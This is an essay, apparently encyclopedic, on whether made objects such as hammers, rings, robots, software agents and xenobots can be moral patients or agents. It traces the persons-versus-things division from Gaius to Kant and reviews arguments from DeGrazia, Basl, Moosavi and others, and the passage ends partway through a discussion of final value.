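# Whether artifacts can be moral patients or moral agents, and what this means for the division between persons and things

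## Persons, things, moral patients and moral agents

The question of the moral status of artifacts, which arises in ethics and also in law, is whether objects that people make can count morally in their own right. Most Western moralists and lawyers have said that they cannot. Someone who destroys a hammer or a painting may have to answer to its owners, users and admirers, but owes nothing to the object itself. That answer rests on an old division between persons, who have rights and deserve respect, and things, which people may own and use. Philosophers have challenged the division on behalf of animals, landscapes and works of art, and more recently on behalf of robots and computer programs that behave in some ways like people and animals.

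An artifact is an object or system that people made for a purpose. The word covers physical objects, such as flint axes and cathedrals, as well as computer programs. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as warmth or pain. A non-sentient artifact is one assumed to lack this capacity.

Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right. Some writers say "moral standing" or "moral considerability" instead. A farmer who asks walkers to keep off his seedlings gives them a reason to step around, but that reason depends on the farmer and lapses if he changes his mind. A child asleep on the path gives them a reason that doesn't depend on anyone else.

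### Patients and agents

A moral patient is a being that others can owe something to and can therefore wrong. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can hold responsible. Most adults are both. An infant is only a patient. Someone who carelessly drops a baby wrongs the baby, but a baby who tips hot tea over a guest has done nothing wrong. In *Is it time for robot rights?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2021) gives the parallel case of animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices. They have rights because harm to them matters, but they have no responsibilities.

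To be a moral patient is to count morally in one's own right. Müller extends "moral status" to agents as well, so in his usage a robot could have moral status merely by being responsible for something, even if nobody could wrong it. Limiting the term to patients is more useful here because it separates the question of whether a machine can be wronged from the question of whether it can be responsible, which are easy to confuse.

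Moral agency requires more than moral patiency. The Kant scholar Christine Korsgaard (2013), in *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law*, argues that obligations can be intelligibly assigned only to an entity that can reach conclusions about what it ought to do and act on them. Acting on them must also be part of how the entity ordinarily functions, so that failing to do so is a sign that something has gone wrong. She notes that followers of David Hume would require less. Hume's benevolent person helps others because he wants to, without thinking of duty, and calling benevolence an obligation means only that people would disapprove of him if he lacked it. Even that person has to recognise what is good for others and be moved by it. Any account has many borderline cases, among which Müller lists children, primates, people under the influence of drugs, social groups and future AI.

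Philosophers disagree about whether anything could be an agent without being a patient. The usual assumption, which goes back to Kant, is that nothing could, because whoever can act morally deserves respect, and whoever deserves respect is a patient. Müller reports this assumption and adds that it may fail for artificial agents. Korsgaard's account of agency suggests how it might fail, since she describes the capacities to reach conclusions about what to do and to act on them without mentioning feeling. She deliberately leaves psychology out because she thinks that groups can be agents too. On her account, a political state qualifies if it has a procedure for making decisions that bind the group and a mechanism that carries them out unless something goes wrong.

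A state has no pains of its own, so if it can be to blame for breaking a treaty, it looks like an agent that feels nothing. But a defender of the Kantian assumption can reply that the state's agency comes from officials and citizens who do feel, or that other states can wrong it by breaking their treaties with it, which would make it a moral patient too.

Legal personality is distinct from moral status. Legislatures let companies own land and sue, and nobody infers that a company can suffer. Müller therefore sets aside whether the law should treat robots as legal persons, on the ground that this has no bearing on which entities have moral status.

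### The smashed vase

Suppose Anna borrows a vase from Ben and smashes it. She has damaged the vase, which can no longer hold water, and harmed Ben, who no longer has it. If she was careless, she has also wronged him, because she owed it to him to be careful.

Damage is a change that makes a thing less suited to its purpose or less valuable to someone. Harm is a setback to a being that has a good of its own, meaning that things can go well or badly for the being itself and not only for its users. A wrong is a breach of a duty owed to someone. People use these words loosely and say without confusion that cheap oil harms an engine. But much of the argument about artifacts depends on whether "harm" in that sentence is a figure of speech.

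The three come apart in practice, and Roman lawyers already had cases. The jurist Gaius, in the *Institutes of Roman Law*, a textbook from the second century AD, explains that loss which a person causes by accident, with neither intention nor negligence, goes unpunished. If Anna stumbles through no fault of her own, then, she damages the vase and harms Ben without wronging him. (She may still have to make good the loss. Gaius holds borrowers responsible for the safe custody of what they borrow, since the loan is to their advantage.)

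A wrong can also occur without damage. Gaius counts it as theft to borrow silver plate for a dinner with friends and take it to the country, or to borrow a horse for a ride and take it into battle, if the borrower knows the owner would refuse. The plate may come back undamaged, so the wrong is entirely between the borrower and the owner.

Anna owes Ben a duty to handle the vase with care. Philosophers call this an indirect duty, meaning that it concerns one being but the person who has it owes it to another, or to himself. A person owes a direct duty to the being it concerns. The two kinds of duty differ in whom a breach would wrong, and an indirect duty can be just as strict as a direct one.

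To find out to whom Anna owes her care, it is safer to ask who would be wronged if she failed to take it than to ask who can release her from the duty. The second question is only a rough guide. Ben can release Anna by telling her not to bother with the vase, but infants cannot release anybody from a duty, and adults still owe them a great deal. The philosopher Michael Cholbi, in *A direct Kantian duty to animals*, treats having moral status as being the object of direct duties. On that understanding, an artifact has moral status only if some way of treating it would wrong the artifact itself, apart from any wrong to its owner, to the public or to oneself.

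Kant gave the distinction its classic wording in a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:442) that Cholbi quotes. He says that people who believe they have duties to non-human beings have mistaken a duty "with regard to" those beings for a duty "to" them. He argues that a duty to another being is a constraint which that being's will places on one's own, and that only a person has a will that can do this. He concludes that a human being has duties only to human beings, himself included. He applied this even to animals, and treated the duty not to be cruel to them as one that people owe to themselves.

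If the premise is right, neither the vase nor any other artifact without a will is a moral patient. But the premise would also exclude newborns, because they do not yet have a will that could bind anyone. A Kantian has to count newborns as moral patients on some other ground, such as the rational nature they will develop, which raises the question of who else might qualify on that ground.

### From Gaius to Kant

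The phrase "persons and things" comes from the way Gaius organizes the law in *Gai Institutiones* (Edward Poste's 1904 edition gives the Latin with an English version). He divides the whole of the law into the law of persons, of things and of actions, by which he means legal proceedings. He starts with persons, and first distinguishes the free from slaves. But slaves also appear under things, in his second book, where his examples of tangible things are land, a slave, clothing, gold and silver. In one form of sale, the buyer took hold of the slave in front of a magistrate and declared him to be his property.

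The law of damage shows what it meant in practice to count as property. Gaius reports that under a statute called the lex Aquilia, anyone who unlawfully killed another man's slave or one of his cattle owed the owner the highest value that the slave or animal had had within the past year. Another chapter of the statute covered inanimate objects that somebody burnt or broke, as Ben's vase would have been, and used their value in the past thirty days. Gaius also says that a slave could not suffer "outrage", the offence of insulting or assaulting a person. His master could suffer it through him if somebody flogged the slave in order to dishonour the master, but there was no standard form of action for a mere punch. In the terms used for the vase, the blow harmed the slave, but the lawyers held that it wronged his owner.

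Roman law did not treat slaves exactly like other property, however. If someone killed a slave, the owner could prosecute the killer for a capital crime instead of suing for the slave's price. According to Gaius, the emperor Antoninus made a master who killed his own slave as liable to punishment as one who killed another man's, and compelled masters guilty of intolerable cruelty to sell their slaves. Gaius approves of these rules because people ought not to make bad use of their lawful rights, and he compares them to the rule that bars spendthrifts from managing their own fortunes. His reason concerns the conduct of owners and does not mention anything the slave deserved, so the protection, though real, has the form of an indirect duty.

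A Roman also could not own everything that the law classed as a thing. Gaius excludes from private ownership whatever the Roman people had consecrated to the gods, ground in which someone had lawfully buried the dead, and the gates and walls of cities. Several of these are artifacts. He even lists free men alongside sacred things when he explains what nobody can acquire by long possession. "Thing" here refers to a department of the law, not to something its owner may treat as he likes. In Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, a reviewer of Korsgaard's lecture suggests that it may be an exaggeration to credit Roman law with a rigid split between persons with rights and things without them, and Gaius's text supports this view.

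Kant cannot have read Gaius's text itself, which was lost to modern scholars until 1816, twelve years after Kant died. Barthold Georg Niebuhr found it that year in the chapter library at Verona, underneath some works of St Jerome. But *The Institutes of Justinian*, the law textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533, names the commentaries of "our Gaius" as a principal source, and its first book, *Of Persons*, repeats his sentence about persons, things and actions almost word for word. Presumably the division reached Kant through this textbook. Korsgaard holds that Kant consciously followed the Roman tradition when he constructed his own moral categories. But his classification of beings by the kind of worth they have was new.

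Kant defines persons and things in the second section of his short 1785 book *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, usually called the *Groundwork* in English. (References such as 4:428 give the volume and page of the standard German edition.) He calls beings that exist by nature and lack reason things, because they have only a relative worth, as means. He calls rational beings persons, because their nature already marks them out as ends in themselves, which nobody may use merely as means.

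Kant's sentence about things concerns beings "whose existence rests indeed not on our will, but on nature". That description fits animals and stones but not hammers, since a hammer exists because somebody wanted one. Kant deals with objects like hammers just before, where he says that whatever people can obtain by their own action has only conditional worth, because it would be worth nothing without the inclinations and needs it serves. Artifacts are therefore the easy case for him, and the sentence about things adds that natural beings without reason also have only conditional worth.

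His argument for putting persons on the other side goes as follows.

1. If all worth were conditional, reason could find no supreme practical principle, and there would be no categorical imperative, that is, no command that binds regardless of what one happens to want.
2. So if there is such a command, something must exist whose worth is absolute.
3. Every human being necessarily conceives of his own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does the same on the same rational ground.
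4. So rational nature is an end in itself for everyone, and each of us must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means.

The conclusion is called the Formula of Humanity. Cholbi explains that "humanity" here means the capacity to set ends according to reason, not the human species. The argument depends most on its third step. Kant admits in a footnote that he offers this step's claim about other rational beings as a postulate and will give the grounds for it in the book's last section.

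The word "merely" also matters. Anna does nothing wrong when she uses Ben as a means by borrowing his vase. But if she gets the vase by promising to return it when she does not intend to, she uses him merely as a means, because he could not agree to what she is really doing. Kant himself gives the example of a false promise. Anna cannot misuse the vase in a comparable way, because it has no ends that she could override.

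A few pages later (4:434-435), Kant expresses the same contrast in terms of dignity and price. In Korsgaard's paraphrase, a person has an inner worth or dignity, while a thing has only a price. Whatever has a price can be replaced by something else of equal price, so if Anna buys Ben an identical vase, he may have nothing left to complain about. Nothing can replace a person in that way, and Kant has already said (4:428) that no other end can be put in the place of an end in itself.

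Having dignity is different from having a very high price or a very great amount of value, as an example from Korsgaard illustrates. People might treat a prince, or a man whom some religion takes to be the embodiment of its god, like a precious object, protecting and cherishing him but never letting him do anything he chooses. They would value him enormously without respecting him as a person, which requires leaving him free to run his own life and treating his ends as worth pursuing. Ralf Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, goes further and recommends speaking of the status of humanity instead of its value. On his reading of Kant, dignity comes with belonging to the group of beings over which a principle of action has to hold universally. On both accounts, admiring a painting, however much, does not give it dignity.

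### What the division claims

By the time it leaves Kant's hands, the division into persons and things contains three claims.

- Nothing is both a person and a thing.
- Everything is either a person or a thing.
- Which of the two something is explains what we owe to it: respect if it is a person, and nothing if it is a thing.

One can accept some of these claims without the others, though people tend to accept or reject them together. Gaius's slave is both a person and a thing, which is compatible with everything being at least one of the two. Korsgaard keeps persons and things apart but thinks that animals are neither. Someone could also accept both claims about sorting and deny that the sorting explains anything. A utilitarian, for whom right action depends on how much happiness and suffering it produces, can agree that every being either has reason or lacks it, and that the line between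 persons and things is therefore real, but still hold that the capacity to suffer, rather than that line, determines what we owe.

Moral status may also come in degrees. The reviewer at Jotwell points to children, whose rights and duties increase as they grow up, and wonders whether moral status is a matter of category at all.

Separating these claims matters for artifacts because a familiar argument against owing them anything relies on two of the claims without stating them. The argument is that a robot is not a person, so it is a thing, so nobody owes it anything. The first step assumes that everything is either a person or a thing, and the second assumes that being a thing settles what we owe it. Enthusiasts for robots sometimes reason in the opposite direction, from the feeling that we owe a machine something to the conclusion that it must be a person. If either assumption is false,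 both arguments fail, and we could owe something to an object without giving it the status of a human being.

### A hammer, a ring, a robot dog and a software agent

Four artifacts will serve as test cases. The first is an ordinary hammer from a hardware shop. It exists to drive nails, and any other of the same make would do as well, so it clearly fits Kant's description of a thing with a price. The second is a wedding ring. It also has a price, which a jeweller can work out from the weight of the gold, but its wearer would not accept an exact copy in exchange and would feel the loss even if nobody else knew about the swap.

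The robot dog's makers programmed it to follow its owner, come when she calls, and whimper when somebody kicks it. The software agent is a program that pursues a goal its user sets, such as keeping a shop's shelves full at the lowest cost. It works out the intermediate steps, places orders, and tries another supplier when one fails to deliver. Computer scientists call such a program an "agent", and Müller points out that this weaker sense of the word raises no question of responsibility. Whether the program could ever be an agent in the moral sense is a separate question. Of the four, only the software agent could arguably fall on either side of Kant's line, since it at least does something that resembles choosing means to an end.

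All four are assumed to feel nothing. On what Müller calls the standard view, a robot would have moral status if it had certain properties, above all sentience, and present robots lack them. The assumption lets us ask whether there are any other grounds for moral status. Whether any actual AI system is sentient is a separate question, which depends on what consciousness is and on evidence about that system. Someone who believed that the robot dog felt the kick would be considering a different case, and would have the same reasons not to kick it as not to kick a real dog.

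## Whether something that feels nothing can be harmed

The most common argument against owing anything to artifacts is that we can wrong only a being that has interests, meaning that some things are good or bad for it, and that only sentient beings have interests. The hammer, the ring, the robot dog and the software agent are not sentient, so on this argument nobody can wrong them.

The philosopher David DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, supports the first premise by asking why it is wrong to torment a cat for fun. The harm to the cat is reason enough, and we have the obligation not to torment her for her own sake. He concludes that a being has moral status if and only if it has interests and moral agents have obligations, based on those interests, about how they treat it. Anna's borrowed vase fails this test because her obligation was based on Ben's interests.

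DeGrazia supports the second premise with comparisons. A car needs oil to run properly, a painting stays beautiful only if vandals leave it alone, and the moon goes on existing only if nothing obliterates it. He denies that these needs are interests, because these things have no point of view from which anything could be welcome or unwelcome. He says the same of plants, which need water to survive and reproduce but cannot care whether they do either. His notion of sentience covers more than bodily pleasure and pain. A robot without a sense of touch would be sentient if it minded getting a child to school late, because minding is itself unpleasant.

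DeGrazia admits that he has motivated this view without proving it. Joel Feinberg's influential 1974 essay on the rights of animals and future generations gives a different reason for thinking that cars and paintings have no interests. He held that "mere things", however valuable, have no good of their own because they have no wishes, urges or aims from which interests could be formed. But a being might have aims without feeling anything, and then Feinberg's reason for excluding the hammer would not exclude that being. Environmental philosophers have looked for such aims in plants, and some theories of well-being allow that machines could have them.

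### From living things to mere things

In 1978 Kenneth Goodpaster proposed that all living things have moral status. He argued that plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves" (quoted in Parisa Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*) make it hard to deny that plants have interests. His proposal needs a distinction between taking an interest in something and having an interest in it. A smoker can have an interest in quitting without caring about it. Similarly, acid in the soil could be bad for a maple even though the maple cannot care about anything.

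W. Murray Hunt replied in 1980 that Goodpaster's reasons for making "being alive" the criterion for moral consideration would equally support "being in existence", a criterion that stones and hammers also meet. Defenders of plants therefore need to give a non-arbitrary explanation of why water is good for a maple, one that does not depend on the wishes of people who like maples. Most of them also want an explanation that does not apply to hammers.

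Philosophers who think something that feels nothing can be harmed usually begin from the observation that organisms have ends, such as survival and reproduction, which their parts serve. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave an account of function that doesn't require God or any other designer. On his account, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but natural selection preserved them because they pumped, so pumping is their function and the noise is a by-product. A heart that cannot pump is therefore defective, while one that pumps silently is not. Philosophers call the account etiological, from the Greek word for cause, because it defines a part's function by its causal history.

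If leaves and roots have functions in this sense, a defender of plants can say that whatever helps a tree towards its ends is good for the tree, even if the tree doesn't want or know anything.

### Basl's parity argument

John Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, argues that anyone who accepts this explanation for trees must accept it for machines and other artifacts. With a hammer as the example, the argument has these steps:

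1. A tree has leaves, roots and bark because of what such parts did for its ancestors.
2. Anything whose parts are there because of their effects has ends.
3. Anything that has ends has a good of its own, and whatever promotes its ends is good for it.
4. So a tree has a good of its own, although it feels nothing.
5. A hammer has a steel head and a long handle because of their effects, since designers selected them for driving nails.
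6. So a hammer has a good of its own too.

If the argument is sound, leaving a hammer out in the rain is bad for the hammer as well as for its owner. Basl calls such interests "teleo interests", or teleological interests. He concludes only that if mindless organisms have them, so do machines. In an earlier paper, *The good of non-sentient entities* (2013), Basl and Ronald Sandler accepted outright that traditional artifacts have a good of their own. They started from synthetic organisms, which are both organisms and artifacts, and found no principled way to include these without also including tables and clocks.

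Nobody doubts that hammers have purposes, though some people have doubted that trees do. Critics have therefore challenged the second and third steps, or looked for a difference between trees and hammers that would make the comparison fail.

In 1976 Christopher Boorse raised a problem for the second step. In his example, a scientist builds a laser with a rubber hose that carries chlorine. The hose breaks, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break persists because it releases gas, so on Wright's account releasing gas seems to be its function, which is absurd. Basl and Sandler answer that the leak explains why the break persists but not why it came about. Natural selection does explain how today's flowers came to produce nectar.

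Basl and Sandler's account still has an odd consequence. Suppose a flower formed by chance and matched an ordinary flower in every internal detail. It would make nectar and attract bees, but it would have no history of selection, and therefore no ends or good of its own. Drought would harm the ordinary flower but not its twin. They accept this because they find it more plausible that acid rain is bad for maples than that identical things must have the same good, and they know of no other explanation of why it is bad for maples.

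The most obvious difference between trees and hammers is that trees are alive. But unless the critic explains what about life matters, saying that only living things have a good assumes what the critic needs to prove. Self-repair is a better candidate. It rules out the hammer, but it would rule out fewer artifacts than its supporters hope, because a computer speeds up its fan when the processor gets hot and isolates infected files. Natural origin is no better a candidate, because biologists can design a microbe with only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce, and taking away its food seems bad for it even though it was designed.

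Many environmental philosophers reply instead that a machine's ends are not its own. In a 1986 book, Paul Taylor called the goals of machines derivative and those of living things original. Basl distinguishes two things this could mean. The first is that machines exist only because we have a use for them. But a field of corn also exists for our use, and a drought would be bad for the corn even if the farmer had abandoned the field. *Hybrids and the Boundaries of Moral Considerability* (Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj and Vincent Blok, 2019) describes an even closer mixture of plant and tool, a tree that engineers have modified to glow in place of a street lamp. It is hard to believe that water would stop being good for a tree because we use it for lighting.

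Alternatively, Taylor could mean that we cannot explain a machine's ends without mentioning somebody else's intentions. Basl replies that the same can be true of people. If parents steer their daughter towards music, their intentions help to explain her ambition, but a place in an orchestra would still be good for her. This shows that an end can come from someone else and still belong to the person who has it, but not that the hammer's end belongs to the hammer. The daughter has made the ambition her own by wanting it, and neither a hammer nor a cornfield can want anything.

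If Basl is right, defenders of plants face a choice that a review of his 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents as a dilemma. They can keep the etiological account and accept that artifacts also have a good, or they can give it up and lose what Basl considers the only available ground for saying that mindless organisms have a good. The parity between organisms and artifacts does not settle which option to take. Someone who is more certain that hammers cannot be harmed than that maples can will conclude that neither can be harmed, and so agree with DeGrazia.

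If artifacts can have a good of their own, some strange consequences follow. For example, exploding should be good for a bomb, because that is its purpose. But many annual plants also die once they have set seed. Anyone who thinks setting seed is good for a plant that dies from it can't reject the claim about the bomb merely because exploding destroys it.

### Who benefits when a thing fulfils its end

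Moosavi finds a weakness in the third step that would remain even if the rest of the argument were right. The thing that has a purpose may not be the thing that benefits when that purpose is fulfilled. My eyes are for seeing, but I am the one who benefits when they see well. An exercise routine is meant to make someone fitter, and nobody thinks the routine is better off when it works.

She also doubts that a history of selection is enough to give anything an end. The philosopher Mark Bedau described a stick that floats down a river, brushes against a rock, and stays there because of the backwash the stick creates. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but making backwash is not an end the stick has. Basl could reply, as he did to Boorse, that the backwash explains only why the stick stays. Bedau's other example is harder for Basl to answer. Clay contains crystals that copy themselves,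 and populations of them can meet the conditions for natural selection, but few people would say that a crystal has ends or that anything is good for it.

Moosavi objects that Basl tries to derive a claim about what is good for something from facts about how it came to exist. *Teleology and biocentrism* (Sune Holm, 2017) examined whether a rival account of function could help defenders of plants. On that account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to keeping the whole system, and therefore itself, going. This seems to exclude hammers, which do nothing to maintain themselves, but it might include flames and hurricanes. Moosavi makes the same objection to this account, because the fact that something keeps itself going does not show that keeping going is good for it. She prefers an account that does not try to reduce functions to purely descriptive facts. She argues that it would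 include organisms and exclude artifacts, but concedes that it has its own limitations.

Her example of the eye seriously weakens the argument that hammers can be harmed, because a hammer is more like an eye than like a person. When a hammer drives a nail well, the obvious beneficiary is whoever wanted the nail in the wall. The example also raises a problem for plants, because someone who thinks the tree itself benefits from healthy roots has to say why, and a history of selection does not explain it. Those who think trees can be harmed but hammers cannot may have to begin with the claim that living well is good for a tree, which they had hoped to explain in terms of functions.

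### Basl on why machines' interests hardly matter

Basl argues in the 2014 paper that even if machines have teleological interests, these are irrelevant in practice, and people may recycle their computers "with impunity". He gives two reasons.

Our interests and those of machines rarely conflict, because we usually want to use a machine for the purpose its designers gave it. Basl notes that hard use is an exception. Braking too sharply and too often, for example, uses the brakes for their proper purpose but wears them out.

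Second, psychological interests take precedence when they conflict with teleological ones. A being has psychological interests because of its mental life, above all because it likes, wants or dislikes things. Someone who does not want children may have an operation that stops the reproductive organs from working as selection shaped them to work. The operation frustrates a teleological interest for the sake of a preference, and Basl thinks it plainly permissible. To show that the number of interests frustrated makes no difference, he imagines biologists who grow a million trees and then destroy them to learn something about the origins of plant life. He thinks the experiment would be permissible if it had no bad side effects, although it would frustrate a vast number of teleological interests for the sake of curiosity.

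The priority applies only to legitimate psychological interests, so it does not cover smashing a million computers for no reason. Basl replies that few people want to do this, and that it would be wrong on so many other grounds that we could not tell whether the computers' interests added to the wrong. He also admits that his tree example will not persuade anyone who thinks the trees matter more than the knowledge.

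Moosavi finds all this unconvincing. People do use machines for purposes other than the intended ones, and she sees no reason why our weakest whims should outweigh a real interest. In his later book, Basl relies on a thought experiment in which the last woman on earth considers destroying her remaining artifacts before she dies. She seems to have no obligation to spare them. Moosavi agrees, but points out that this could equally well be because the artifacts' interests do not matter morally or because the artifacts have no interests. The second explanation is simpler, and Basl's examples give no reason to prefer the first.

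Even the best-known argument that hammers have interests implies no practical change in how people may treat them. Basl does not deny that artifacts can matter in other ways, for example through the intrinsic value that Luciano Floridi's information ethics attributes to all informational objects.

### Desires without feelings

Another objection to the sentience argument starts from theories of human well-being. In *Artificial Moral Patients*, Howard Nye and Tugba Yoldas sort these theories into three kinds.

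Experientialist theories hold that only conscious experiences are good or bad in themselves for anyone. Theories of motivation fulfilment hold that what benefits a being is getting the things it wants for their own sake. Objective list theories hold that several goods, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, benefit people regardless of how much they want them.

If an experientialist theory is true, the software agent has no welfare. Theories of motivation fulfilment are more likely to grant it welfare, because they allow harms that nobody feels. Basl gives the example of two men, Sam and Sham, whose lives are alike except that Sham's wife is unfaithful and he will never find out. Many people judge that Sham has the worse life, especially if he wanted a faithful wife. His unfulfilled desire is bad for him even though it doesn't change his experience.

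If desires can affect welfare even without feelings, perhaps a being that had only desires could have a welfare. The software agent wants the shelves full, in some sense of "want". When a supplier fails to deliver, the agent does not get what it wants, and an advocate of desire-based welfare could say this is bad for the agent as well as for the shopkeeper, even though the agent feels no disappointment.

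The answer depends largely on what counts as a desire. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds nothing to an explanation in terms of a switch and a boiler. Nye and Yoldas set a higher standard, taken from the philosopher J. T. Whyte. A system represents that something is true if it has a state that, together with its goals, causes behaviour that would achieve those goals if that thing were true. It has a goal if it has a state that, together with its representations, causes behaviour that would achieve the goal if those representations were accurate. For instance, when the software agent registers that a shelf is empty, this state and the goal of full shelves together cause it to place an order.

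These definitions explain goals and representations in terms of each other. To avoid circularity, Whyte adds basic goals, which he defines by what satisfies them. Attaining a basic goal temporarily stops it from influencing behaviour and makes the system more likely to repeat whatever led to success. Someone who longs for the taste of cherries stops longing when she gets some, and will know where to go next time. A punch in the stomach would also end the longing, but it would not satisfy the goal, because it would not make her more likely to seek another punch.

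The states must also be flexible. A chess program acts as if it wanted to capture its opponent's queen, but it can't apply the idea of capture outside chess, whereas a person can combine that idea with countless other beliefs and goals. Nye and Yoldas therefore thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that any AI system then in existence had real goals, and they suggested watching exploratory robots and personal assistants for the first signs of them. Programs built on large language models are a harder case for this test than a chess program, because they can handle both a shop's stock and its tax return.

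None of the definitions mentions feeling, but Nye and Yoldas do not conclude that a being without feelings could be a patient. They argue that a patient must have mental states, and suggest that representing and being motivated may be a large part of what feeling is. An itch, for example, represents a disturbance in the skin and includes an urge to scratch. If they are right, a machine with real desires might already have some of what makes up feeling, and it may be harder to build a being that wants things but feels nothing than to imagine one.

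Those who think welfare requires feeling can also reply that Sham is a poor model for the software agent, because he feels a great deal even though he does not feel this particular harm. DeGrazia thinks that caring about an aim would typically bring satisfaction or frustration, and that a state that merely steers behaviour is not caring. Basl holds that an authentic life is good only for beings with certain mental capacities. A driving program that runs inside a simulation is mistaken about its situation, but he finds it unnatural to say that this makes it worse off.

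Experience alone does not seem to be enough for welfare. Basl imagines a consciousness that can see colours and do nothing else. It has no emotional response to red or to darkness, so switching off the light does not harm it. If a being has interests because it can mind what happens to it, then whether something that feels nothing can be harmed depends on whether minding has to feel like something.

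Neither side has a conclusive argument. Those who think desire without feeling is enough for harm have to explain why a flexible system benefits from success when a thermostat does not, and a wider range of behaviour does not obviously create someone to benefit. Their opponents have to explain why Sham's unfelt loss counts only because he has feelings about other things. The opponents' task looks easier, because Sham feels love for his wife and that love makes her fidelity matter to him, whereas the software agent has nothing comparable.

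### Whether learning makes a difference

Moosavi (2023), in *Will intelligent machines become moral patients?*, argues that machine learning brings the software agent no closer to having a good of its own, even if the agent acquired its methods through training and pursues intermediate goals that nobody foresaw. She allows that an intelligent machine could in principle be a moral patient. But she takes it as plausible that traditional artifacts, such as hammers, have no good of their own, and that nothing without one can be a moral patient. She finds no reason to think that further advances in machine learning, which is what enables intelligent machines to improve, will give them a good of their own.

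Suppose that training teaches the software agent to predict demand and bargain with suppliers. The agent becomes better at keeping shelves full, but the shopkeeper still set that goal and still gains when the agent achieves it. Like sharpening a knife, the training improves the tool without giving it more at stake.

Basl would reject Moosavi's starting point, since he thinks that hammers have interests if trees do. For him, learning would change what interests a thing has, not whether it has any. Whyte's definition of a basic goal raises another difficulty for Moosavi. One half of the definition requires that success make a system repeat what led to it, and some training methods match this by reinforcing whatever behaviour earns a high score. The other half requires a state within the system that drives its behaviour and subsides once the system attains its object, and a score that engineers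 compute during training need not correspond to any such state. So on a desire-based theory, learning could matter only if it produced real desires, and improved performance does not show that it has.

### Xenobots

A xenobot is a tiny organism that scientists build from frog cells. In *Consider the xenobot*, Joshua Gellers and Magdalena Hoły-Łuczaj (2026) use it to revisit the moral status of intelligent machines. They explain in the conference draft that a computer program generates many designs and keeps those that perform best at certain tasks. Scientists then build the best designs from the stem cells of African clawed frog embryos. A team reported the first xenobots in 2020. Later versions could move through water, heal after damage, behave as a group and replicate themselves. They cannot yet do any useful work, though their makers hope they will one day clean up pollution or deliver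 medicine.

Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj choose xenobots because they meet almost every condition that environmental philosophers have used to exclude artifacts from moral consideration. A xenobot is an individual made of living cells, and it seems to pursue biological goals. The only condition it clearly fails is having come into existence without human intervention, which the cases of the corn and the minimal microbe have already made doubtful as a condition.

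On DeGrazia's account, a xenobot has no moral status, since it is probably not sentient. Goodpaster would grant it moral status if it is alive, but Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj think whether it is alive is open to question, even though it moves and heals. A desire-based theory would probably exclude it, because swimming and healing do not require representations and goals that combine flexibly. Moosavi's argument about machine learning does not apply, because a xenobot's claim to a good of its own rests on its living cells rather than on learning. She also calls it implausible that synthetic organisms lack interests merely because natural selection did not produce them.

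On Basl's account, the answer is more complicated because a xenobot has two histories of selection. Frog evolution selected the way its cells hold together and repair wounds, and the computer program selected its shape for a task such as moving, so healing and moving look like ends. Replication does not look like an end in a xenobot whose shape was not selected for replication, because frogs do not reproduce that way. Stopping such a xenobot from copying itself would then not harm it. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj count replication among a xenobot's biological goals without asking what selected for it.

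They think the strongest case for giving xenobots moral consideration rests on Hunt's criterion, "being in existence". Xenobots meet it because they are concrete individuals whose integrity people can damage or destroy. In the paper, they argue that once something qualifies in this way, we must consider all of its capacities, so we need a justification for stopping a xenobot from moving, healing or replicating. They leave open how much weight this should have compared with the interests of people and animals.

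This criterion covers far more than xenobots, since hammers and rings are also individual objects that people can damage. It may exclude software agents, because in earlier work Hoły-Łuczaj restricted moral status to physical artifacts, on the ground that digital ones have no physical integrity to lose. A theory based on desires would instead rank software agents above hammers and rings. The criterion also turns all damage into harm, because it treats a loss of integrity as a setback to the object's own interests. If Anna breaks Ben's vase, she would harm the vase itself, but the only reason for saying so is that the vase existed and is now in pieces. A xenobot has a better claim than the vase because it heals and moves as simple organisms do. It is therefore a good example against the view that nothing people make could have a good of its own, but it gives no reason to think that a hammer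 has one.

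## Valuing objects for their own sake without owing them anything

An object can matter a great deal even if nothing is good or bad for it. People who lose a wedding ring may still grieve for it after the insurer has paid, and people are appalled to hear that someone has slashed a painting they would never have gone to see. Philosophers say that such objects have final value, meaning that they are valuable for their own sake and not only as a means to something else. If we ought to protect an object because of its final value, we may seem to owe it that protection, which would make the ring a moral patient even though it has no interests.

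### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that philosophers often conflate the question of whether a thing is good as an end or as a means (final or instrumental value) with the question of whether it has its value in itself or gets it from another source (intrinsic or extrinsic value). If all extrinsic value were instrumental, a thing that is good only because people enjoy it would be a mere means to pleasure.

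Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a plastic parka that kept them warmer, so they don't value it only as a means, and its value is final. But its value is also extrinsic, because nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on what it costs and what it symbolizes.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, accept that final value can be extrinsic but think that "source" is ambiguous in Korsgaard's argument. People's desires might give an object its value even if they want it purely for its shape and colour. Its value would then depend on its internal features, and in that sense would still be intrinsic. Similarly, whether a chess move is legal depends on where the pieces stand, although the conventions of chess make those positions matter. A clearer example of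 extrinsic final value would be an object that we value for its own sake because of its relation to something else.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Diana, Princess of Wales. Its admirers value it because she owned it, a fact about its history that no copy could share. The two philosophers say that a wish for a connection with her may explain why people came to value the dress, but that those who idolize Diana do not value it only as a means to that connection. They compare the dress to an untouched wilderness, which would keep its value for us even if we could never go there.

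### Lincoln's pen and sentimental value

Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Value*, argued that an object's value for its own sake may depend partly on its usefulness. His example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan thinks that we could reasonably value the pen for its own sake because of that use, though it is long past, and that destroying the pen would make the world poorer.

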